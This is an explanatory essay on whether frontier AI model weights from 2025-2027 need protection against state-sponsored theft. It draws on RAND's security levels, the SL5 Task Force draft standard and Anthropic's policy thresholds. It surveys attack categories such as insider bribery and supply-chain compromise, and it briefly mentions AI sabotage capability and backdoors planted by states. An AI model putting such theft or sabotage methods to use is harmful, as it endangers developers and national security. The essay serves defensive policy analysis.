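# Whether frontier AI models of 2025 to 2027 already warrant defense against state actors

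## What is to be protected, and from whom

A frontier AI model is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models by having computers process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output becomes useful. The finished weights are stored as files in a data center, and anyone with a copy of the files and enough chips can run the model.

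Developers have always had a commercial reason to guard model weights. Since about 2023, people have also worried that a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights of a model that helps with cyberattacks, weapons or AI research, and then use the model however it liked. Good corporate security can stop many criminals, but stopping a determined state takes much stronger measures, which are expensive and slow researchers down. Experts disagree about whether the models of 2025 to 2027 already warrant those measures.

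### Why a thief would want the weights

The standard treatment of the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a nonprofit American research organization. It concentrates on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in a model's development: the chips, the data and the training methods. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text, but a state that wanted to run a stolen model on a large scale would still need a great many chips.

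A thief also escapes the developer's controls. Ordinary customers use a frontier model through the developer's online service, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that a thief can remove that training. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works on the strongest level of protection.

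Besides weights, developers hold algorithmic insights worth stealing, meaning knowledge of how to train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Stolen weights provide "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research. An insight can't be run, but a state with enough chips, data and engineers can apply it to one model after another, so it may be more valuable in the long run. Insights are also far harder to guard, because they are held in code, documents and people's memories and can leak in a conversation.

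By contrast, a model's weights are a large, discrete object. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. That size makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice or block, and most people who use a model at work never need to read the file. So a developer has a better chance of protecting the weights than any other asset, though protecting them does not necessarily protect its whole lead.

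Theft of weights is also permanent, because a company cannot change a stolen copy of a model the way it can replace a stolen password. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the thief can make more copies or pass them on. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, neither of which concerns a state.

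Guarding the weights of an open-weight model against state actors would achieve nothing, because the developer has already published them for anyone to download.

### RAND's scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. It then defined five classes of attack, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level should hold against the attack class with the same number, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

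| Class of attack | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical cases | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with fewer means but real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
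| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

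The classes describe operations, not the organizations that run them. The same intelligence service can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly it wants what each has.

To work out what each level must withstand, RAND's authors listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
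- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- gaining unusual access to data or networks, for instance by eavesdropping
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND's list of attack vectors runs from everyday trickery to armed break-ins and even a military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

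The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector. In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) gives the example of an attack on an existing flaw in the software a model runs on. An amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting the flaw, while the most sophisticated state would have more than an 80 percent chance.

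These estimates differ from the odds of stealing a model. The experts assumed an average technology company with SL1 security, which is less than a serious AI developer has. They also counted an attack as a success if it moved the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft needed several more steps. On the other hand, they scored one operation at a time, and a valuable model may attract many.

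The scores for states are less certain than the scores for criminals. Each score is a rough center of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, partly because of secrecy. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, the public record understates the threat, but outsiders have no good way to tell by how much.

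### "State actors" means two different things

A call for defense against state actors can mean SL4, which is meant to stop OC4 operations, or the much more demanding SL5, which is meant to stop OC5 operations. An OC4 operation is routine work for a major intelligence service. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 a year, which seems plausible given a press report cited in its study that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, and even the strongest states run only a handful.

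*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, uses the same benchmark of about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. Some states may exceed even that. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, a co-author of the 2024 study who directs RAND's center on AI and security, estimated that top states can spend billions and stressed that they combine digital, physical and insider attacks. A state has also already paid for much of its infrastructure and many of its tools, so one more theft costs it far less than building the capability from scratch.

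SL4 requires the developer to isolate the systems that store the weights, use hardware to limit how fast data can leave them, and build four independent layers of security. SL5 also requires a storage network with no outside connection, tight limits on who may supply hardware and software, and eight independent layers instead of four.

RAND is more confident about the lower of these two levels. It defines SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, and SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. In May 2025 Thiergart informally guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, still short of even SL4.

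SL4 may not be a safe middle option, because a state that fails with a standard operation can try again with a bigger one. How much SL4 protects a model against the strongest states therefore depends on how highly they rank it among the other things they want to steal.

### When a model warrants protection

RAND does not say which security level each model needs, but its 2024 study lists some relevant factors: the model's capabilities, whether they threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. The study also acknowledges a lively debate over how far different models need securing, if at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about insights two years later, also leave others to weigh the costs and benefits.

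The weighing itself has a simple form. A model warrants a level of protection when the harm that the protection averts is greater than its cost:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the chance that a state steals the weights under the developer's existing security, p₁ is the chance under the stronger level, L is the expected loss if the theft happens, and C is the full cost of the protection. Five quantities decide the result:

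- What the model can do. This sets an upper limit on L.
- What the theft adds. L includes only the marginal uplift, meaning what the thief can do with the stolen model beyond what it could do with the other tools open to it. If a free model is nearly as good, L is small however capable the stolen one is.
- How far protection lowers the chance of theft, which is p₀ − p₁. This depends on whether states are trying and on whether the defenses would stop them.
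- What protection costs in money and in slower research.
- What harm comes from the secrecy that protection brings, for example if outsiders find it harder to check what a developer is doing. This belongs in C as well.

SL4 and SL5 need separate answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose SL4 would cost $1 billion and cut the chance of theft over a model's useful life from 30 percent to 10 percent. It would be worth the money if a theft would do more than $5 billion of damage. Suppose SL5 would cost another $5 billion and cut the chance from 10 percent to 5 percent. That extra step would be worth the money only if a theft would do more than $100 billion of damage. Someone who expects a theft to do between $5 billion and $100 billion of damage could reasonably support SL4 but not SL5.

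The values of p₀ and p₁ are very uncertain. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought SL3 measures could hold off every attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The case for SL5 depends on the truth being somewhere between these views. If SL3 is enough, money spent on SL4 and SL5 is mostly wasted, and if no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, SL5 would hardly lower the chance of a top-priority theft.

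L also depends on whose losses are counted. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies feel only a fraction of the harm that a compromise of their systems could cause, and that a company which invests heavily in security on its own falls behind competitors that do not. A level of protection can therefore pass the test when L includes society's losses even if it fails when L includes only the company's. Society's losses are the relevant ones for public policy, but people disagree about how to count a theft that narrows one country's capability lead over another, since the first country loses and the second gains.

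All five quantities can differ between models from 2025, 2026 and 2027. Capability has been rising, which raises L. But a 2025 model becomes less worth stealing once freely available models catch up with it, so the case for guarding it can weaken even as the case for guarding its successor grows.

People who worry about theft have often had future models in mind. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, an article about an early version of the RAND study, Nevo was less concerned about the models of that time than about the ones he could imagine within two years. RAND published that version in 2023, so the two years he had in mind ended around the end of 2025. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues look further ahead. A primary use they give for SL5 is at a developer close to fully automating its own AI research.

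RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* warned that the measures needed against the most capable attackers (SL5) might take about five years to develop and deploy. A developer that doesn't start until a model clearly warrants SL5 will probably not have it in place when that model arrives.

There are three main positions. Some people think the latest models, including internal models that developers use but have not released, are already valuable or dangerous enough to justify the cost of defending them against state actors. Others, including Nevo, want to prepare now and decide later. They would build the means to raise security quickly, which they call optionality, without using all of it yet. A third group thinks stealing a current model would add too little to what a state can already do to justify the expense, delay and secrecy that such a defense would involve.

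## The case for state-level protection now

People who want developers to defend their models against states right away think that the best models of 2025 and 2026 are already strategic assets. Politicians, former officials and analysts have each made parts of the case. At its strongest it runs like this:

1. The best models already give their holders a military and economic advantage.
2. Stealing a model costs far less than building one.
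3. Nobody can reverse a theft, and the owner may not even notice it.
4. A company bears only part of the loss when a state steals its model, so it spends too little on preventing theft.
5. Secure facilities take years to build, while models advance in months.
6. Therefore developers should start protecting their models against states now, and governments should help them or make them do it.

Jason Ross Arnold's *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) comes closest to arguing all of this in one place. Arnold, who has also written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had proposed that the law require developers to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold welcomed disclosure but thought it would do nothing to stop spies. He wanted the companies "treated like strategic national assets"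 and compared them to private nuclear facilities.

Arnold proposes sorting models into three tiers by risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would face safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for the models' weights and new algorithms. High-risk models would fall under rules close to military ones, with the government auditing the data centers, classifying the models and methods as state secrets, and vetting the staff. A task force of executives, scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between tiers, using criteria such as a model's capacity for autonomous decisions and strategic planning. Arnold therefore leaves open whether any model of August 2025 belonged in the top tier.

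On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, as Alexandra Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He asked for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their defenses. He warned that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click, and that a theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity. The second warning is graver, but it mostly supports SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and well-funded terrorists. It supports defense against states only if a state might pass on its stolen copy or lose control of it.

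Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley have raised the same worry. In letters published in April, they asked nine AI companies whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Senator Banks's office, 2026).

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the newspaper that AI companies should "frankly be required" to do much more about security, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She was calling for binding rules, but she did not specify a security level.

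### Aschenbrenner's earlier version

The argument for state-level protection predates the models of 2025 to 2027. Nearly every step of it appears in *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. But Aschenbrenner did not think model weights were the urgent thing to protect at the time. "Securing model weights doesn't matter that much right now," he wrote, because stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for the Chinese Communist Party.

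He wanted developers to protect their algorithmic insights at once. He thought companies were already working out the methods that would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He estimated that keeping these methods secret could be worth as much to the United States as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs only about threefold.

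Aschenbrenner cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for use in a bomb project, and he reluctantly kept the result unpublished after appeals from his colleague Leo Szilard. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published figure to check his own against. The German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it. Because Fermi withheld a finding, the precedent applies better to research insights than to model weights.

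Aschenbrenner expected model weights to become critical later. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could use it to automate its own research and catch up even from far behind. He thought AGI might be three to four years away and that securing weights would probably take "many years" of preparation, so he argued that the work had to begin in 2024.

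He also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. No public evidence settles whether they did, but Chinese developers have kept making progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power. They partly credit algorithmic innovations, including distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and do not allege theft. Alper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained of many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, while few known cases involve stolen weights.

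Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast was that Chinese developers would get stuck without the American breakthroughs, but they seem to have found or copied enough by other means to keep going. An undetected theft would leave the same public record, though, so nobody can conclude that the breakthroughs weren't stolen.

Aschenbrenner's decision to put insights ahead of weights has also become harder to defend. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, which weakens his reason for not worrying about weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that a developer that wants to protect its insights must first secure the underlying models' weights to an appropriate level and then add further measures, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's urgency about insights therefore has a reason to guard weights now, even those that would be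 of little use to a thief on their own.

### How cheap theft is

Aschenbrenner argues that an adversary can match "your trillions of dollars and your smartest minds" just by stealing a file. How much money theft saves depends on the size of the operation. RAND's budget limit for a standard state operation (OC4) is $10 million, far below the reported $78 million for training GPT-4. A top-priority operation (OC5) can cost up to $1 billion, about five times the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra, so a state that spent that much to steal a single model of that generation would save nothing.

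The strongest newer models take billions of dollars of investment, according to newsit.gr's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, an account of the Financial Times article. Training costs also understate what a thief saves, because the thief benefits from earlier research and failed experiments without paying for them. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

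China may be limited more by chips than by money. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate as Anthropic's head of national security policy, said that China meaningfully lags the United States only in computing power, because it can't make enough advanced AI chips. If he is right, a stolen model would be worth more to China than its training cost suggests, because China wouldn't have to use scarce chips to train it, though it would still need chips to run it.

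A case at Google gives some support to the claim that a theft may go unnoticed. According to the indictment that Aschenbrenner cites, an engineer copied AI code into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner thinks Google caught the engineer only because he behaved conspicuously afterwards, for example by promoting startups in China. But code is much smaller than a frontier model's weights, and terabytes of weights could not be copied through a notes application, so the case is better evidence of how easily insights can leak.

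### Why companies might spend too little

Supporters of light regulation reply that AI companies already have strong reasons to be careful, since they too don't want China to dominate the field. Arnold doubts this is enough, because the companies still operate as ordinary commercial ventures while foreign intelligence services treat them as strategic targets. Aschenbrenner argues that competition discourages security. If security slows one company's research by 10 percent, that company loses ground to its rivals, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted the delay. RAND's Sella Nevo makes a similar point about market failure.

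Neuberger's proposal fits this diagnosis. A rule binding every American developer would slow them all, so none would fall behind the others by complying. It would not slow foreign competitors.

Aschenbrenner answers the worry that security would slow research by arguing that America would do better to keep a national edge with research at 90 percent of full speed than to have everything stolen. The comparison assumes that theft is certain without the protection and impossible with it. If the protection only makes theft less likely, the choice depends on how much it lowers the risk and how large a lead is at stake. Suppose strong security slows research by 10 percent, or about 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out a 12-month capability lead. The security is worth the delay if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points. If the lead is only four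 months, it has to cut the chance by more than 30 points.

Apart from Aschenbrenner's 10 percent, these numbers are only illustrations, and they leave out any harm a thief might do with the model. But they show that the argument from national advantage weakens as the lead shrinks, because there is less reason to slow down to protect a smaller lead. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets.

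### Present models and expected ones

Many of the gravest warnings concern models that did not yet exist. Arnold's greatest fear is that China will reach advanced AGI first and gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". Chhabra, who works for one of the companies in the race, told the Senate that American military and economic leadership "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier", which is also mostly a claim about where the race is heading. Khanna called the next two years "the defining moment for the US-China AI race" at a hearing in December 2026, according to IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. Although he worries about losing the lead, he also wants a global pause on AGI and on AI that improves itself.

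Arnold's claims about the present are mainly that foreign spies are active and the companies are vulnerable. He thinks Chinese intelligence services are "very likely" targeting American labs and probably already have access to important secrets, including weights. He relies here on a report by Gladstone AI, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which concludes that foreign powers have likely penetrated the labs. He also repeats a description of the labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Aschenbrenner had quoted the same words from the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen also said that China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research, but he labeled this his own assumption.

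Even if all of that is true, it is better evidence of how likely theft is than of how much damage theft would do. A foreign intelligence service's interest in a model is weak evidence that the model is valuable, because stealing takes few resources and these services collect many things in case they turn out to be useful.

China's security minister has provided more direct evidence about existing models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen was describing a threat to China but did not accuse anyone of having used either model against it. Still, his ministry oversees China's intelligence apparatus, which has an obvious reason to want copies of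 models it considers a threat.

American officials went further in early December 2026, when, according to Daily Sabah, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Adversaries who obtained the discoveries, by theft or through their own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

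The NSA's warning is the best evidence in this debate that AI companies already hold something of great strategic value. It is a less straightforward argument for protecting weights, because a spy could steal a mathematical discovery as a document without touching the model. Protecting the weights would keep a thief from using the model to rediscover the result, but it would not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently.

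### SL5 now, SL4 now or an early start

If RAND's 2024 estimate that SL5 would take about five years is roughly right, nobody can have it in 2026. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, gives the same figure. Some of the delay is outside the developers' control. The Gladstone report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, notes that AI chip fabrication and packaging take place largely in Taiwan and warns that moving vulnerable supply chains to the United States "will take years".

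More spending by the companies might not be enough. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even if the companies ran a crash program to improve security, China could probably still steal an AGI's weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. This is one person's informal guess, but it is consistent with RAND's view that SL5 requires help from the national security community.

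A full five-year SL5 program that began at the end of 2026 would finish around the end of 2031, and by then newer models will almost certainly have overtaken those of 2026. So the value of today's models can't by itself justify the program. Its advocates have to rely on what they expect later models to do.

SL4 is a more plausible demand for the models that exist now. It is meant to stop standard operations, which make theft the best bargain because they cost no more than $10 million and the model cost billions. If SL4 stopped those, a state would have to use a top-priority operation, and it can run so few of these that it would have to give up another target. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the general point that a company's level of security matters even if it can't withstand the top cyber operations.

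SL4 would also suit the schedule Aschenbrenner proposed. In 2024 he thought China had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and was not yet making its most extreme efforts, so American companies should first stay ahead of ordinary economic espionage and then tighten security quickly, with government help, as foreign interest grew. Chen's article suggests that this interest has grown.

The six-line argument doesn't establish that SL4 is worth having now. It doesn't estimate what SL4 would cost or how far it would reduce the chance of theft. It also assumes that a stolen model would give a state a large advantage over what it could do with its own models or with free ones. Without those figures, we can't apply the test (p₀ − p₁) × L > C. Companies at or just below SL3 also couldn't move to SL4 immediately. According to Gupta, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has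 studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access.

The argument for starting early holds even if today's models are worthless to a foreign state. It requires only that a model worth protecting might arrive before the protection could be ready. Aschenbrenner adds that the American government will eventually insist on strict security, and that companies will lose less research time if they introduce it in stages than all at once.

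Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise organizations that think they may eventually need the top two levels to plan now for the slowest parts, such as buildings, staff vetting and supply chain checks, even if full use is years away.

Someone can accept all this and still doubt that the models of 2025 and 2026 are strategic assets. To justify SL4 for today's models, an advocate has to show that losing one to a state would do serious damage.

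## The case for preparing now and deciding later

Someone who doubts that today's models are strategic assets can still support starting now on the slow parts of state-level protection, and deciding whether each model needs that protection once its abilities are known.

### What Nevo asks for

RAND's Sella Nevo is probably the best-known advocate of SL5. His essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP in 2025, argues that the United States should be able to protect AI systems from the most capable states "if it becomes strategically important to do so", a more conditional goal than the title suggests. The White House would coordinate two to three years of work on the tools needed for this, but developers would not have to deploy all of them immediately. Nevo leaves open whether the government should eventually require companies to use the tools, reward them for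 doing so or leave the choice to them. The 2026 insights report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which Nevo co-wrote, is conditional in the same way.

His first reason for starting early is that the country is coming to depend on AI. When he wrote the essay, Google and Microsoft claimed that AI wrote as much as 30 percent of their code. The share of companies using AI to manage their cybersecurity had risen from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024.

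This dependence matters more for sabotage than for theft. A state that secretly altered a widely used model could do great harm without running a copy itself, and a free model that was nearly as good would not reduce that harm. In Nevo's main example of a harm that companies don't bear, a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in an AI system to exploit in a future war, and the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. So part of his case for SL5 doesn't depend on how much a thief would gain from the weights.

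He cites competing companies' published plans at the time as evidence that they won't pay for enough security by themselves. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

The last part of his argument is about time. If American security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, Nevo thinks the country would still be years away from being able to do it. His program to close that gap has five parts:

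- **Software.** The NSA would give developers better ways to check their code for weaknesses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would work on replacing insecure software and on proving mathematically that programs behave as intended.
- **Hardware.** The government would help chipmakers adopt anti-tamper technology, some of which it has so far kept to itself. It would also trace where components come from and might stockpile the most critical ones.
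- **Personnel.** Federal agencies would design background checks for staff with sensitive access, following a precedent from the nuclear industry. They would also help developers build systems that let employees use weights without being able to copy or alter them.
- **Facilities.** The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would build small pilot sites, then full-scale SL5 data centers costing tens of billions of dollars.
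- **Operations.** The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter as a test, using the methods of a real foreign service.

Nevo says that creating the option of stronger defenses doesn't by itself slow AI progress. That is plausible for research on tools, since the heavy restrictions apply only when a developer starts using the tools. The full-scale data centers are a bigger commitment, because the government would have spent most of the money even if no model turned out to need them.

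The pilot sites fit the idea of an option better. They would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. Besides testing equipment and handling sensitive government work, they would provide "emergency" hosting for models found to be critical only after training.

Moving a model to a more secure facility in an emergency might come too late, because the model would have been trained and tested under weaker security and a state might already have copied it. The developer would also have to destroy or lock up every other copy, which would mean withdrawing the model if customers were already using it. The move would work best for a model used only internally, whose developer noticed the danger early.

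The economics of preparation resemble those of insurance. Preparing is worthwhile if

q × B > K

Here K is the cost of preparing, and q is the chance that a model warranting SL5 arrives before SL5 would otherwise be ready. B is the benefit of having SL5 in time, minus the cost of using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K is $2 billion and q is 20 percent. Preparing then makes sense if B is more than $10 billion.

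### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart's SL5 Task Force is trying to create the option that Nevo describes. The nonprofit group was founded in March 2025, and its technical side has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. It wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and developers to be able to activate it within six months of choosing to. In May 2025, Thiergart described the goal as having the option within three years, ideally sooner.

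In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the group's standard, which adds requirements to an existing American government catalog of security controls. This version covers only measures involving buildings, hardware and staff, because a developer needs years to arrange them. Later versions will cover the rest.

The buildings would follow many of the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier, generally without windows, and shielding would stop electromagnetic signals from leaking out. People would enter through a double set of interlocking doors and could not bring in wireless devices. Ordinary data centers are a poor starting point because, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes, current standards rarely recommend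 enough protection against leaking signals, except for classified sites.

The standard also calls for AI chips that decrypt data only inside themselves, block access from the computer they are plugged into, and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this, since some of their protections rely on a separate processor and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Chipmakers have to include such features before a design goes to the factory, so a developer that wants them in 2029 needs to talk to its suppliers years earlier.

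The standard sets five levels of sensitivity for staff, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private companies can vet people well enough without the government's help.

The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", sealed sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware would cap how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the cap is 10 kilobytes per second. An intruder who had beaten every other defense would still need more than six years to copy the whole model out. But the same cap would limit the model's useful output to fewer than 2,000 words of text per second. A real developer would need a higher cap, which would also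 let an intruder steal the weights faster. According to the standard, the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

Because the network has no outside connection, a developer following this draft couldn't offer a protected model to the public online. The draft is therefore a poor fit for the main commercial models of 2026, but it would suit an internal model that does AI research.

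Under the draft standard, each organization sets its own capability thresholds for deciding which models need SL5. The draft also depends on solutions to some open problems. For example, a developer would have to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt its models, but the best available methods can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the strongest states. If not, developers may be unable to train one model across several locations, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

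The goal is to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029, but the task force worries that this will be too late for the moment when SL5 matters most. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, unless something changes, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate its own research.

### What could be ready for the models of 2026 and 2027

In February, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" to explain why it was revising its safety policy. Less than six months later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claimed that one kind of SL5 facility "can be implemented today using proven technologies". This goes further than Nevo (2025), who wrote that no existing facility or plan could both fully use a frontier model and defend it against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

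The two RAND claims conflict less than they appear to, because the newer one covers only data centers that run finished models. The design splits the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components work as specified. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and still wants others to do the detailed design and prototyping. Proven components are a good reason to start building, but they don't show that a whole facility would withstand an OC5 operation.

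No developer will be able to train a 2026 or 2027 model under SL5, or sell it widely from an SL5 facility. At most, it seems that a small SL5 site could take in a finished model toward the end of that period, and only if construction starts soon and goes well. For nearly all these models, the choice is whether to move to SL4 or stay at roughly SL3 while developers prepare for SL5.

A developer that builds SL4's isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data has also done part of the work for SL5. But if it constructs an SL4 building without planning for SL5, it may be unable to add the shielding later. A developer preparing for SL5 should therefore build SL4 differently, even if it never activates SL5.

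The American government has begun some preparation. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers threats and security gaps. The draft offers only basic recommendations, far short of Nevo's program. But *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggests that the final version could influence what federal agencies require when they buy AI services.

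### Anthropic's version

Anthropic also ties stronger security to what models can do, but it concentrates on SL4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists four capabilities and links two of them to SL4:

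| What the model can do | Weight security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep its current protections, called ASL-3, or better |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses |
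| Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | No level named | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development and outside review |

Both SL4 thresholds are high. To meet the one for novel weapons, a model would have to let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. These weapons could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

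For now, the research threshold concerns AI research, and a model can cross it in two ways. The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or Anthropic could see or expect AI progress at twice the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for a large part of the increase.

Anthropic and the SL5 Task Force disagree about how much security this second capability requires. Anthropic wants a strong argument that even teams backed by top states won't become much more able to cause a catastrophe, but it thinks this would likely mean roughly SL4 security. The task force treats the capability as a primary case for SL5. Its position seems better matched to the threat, because a state would surely give such a model top priority. Anthropic's wording does leave room for more than SL4, since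 it says developers should set requirements according to the strongest plausible attackers. Anthropic would also exempt attackers who had joined a credible safety regime covering the whole industry.

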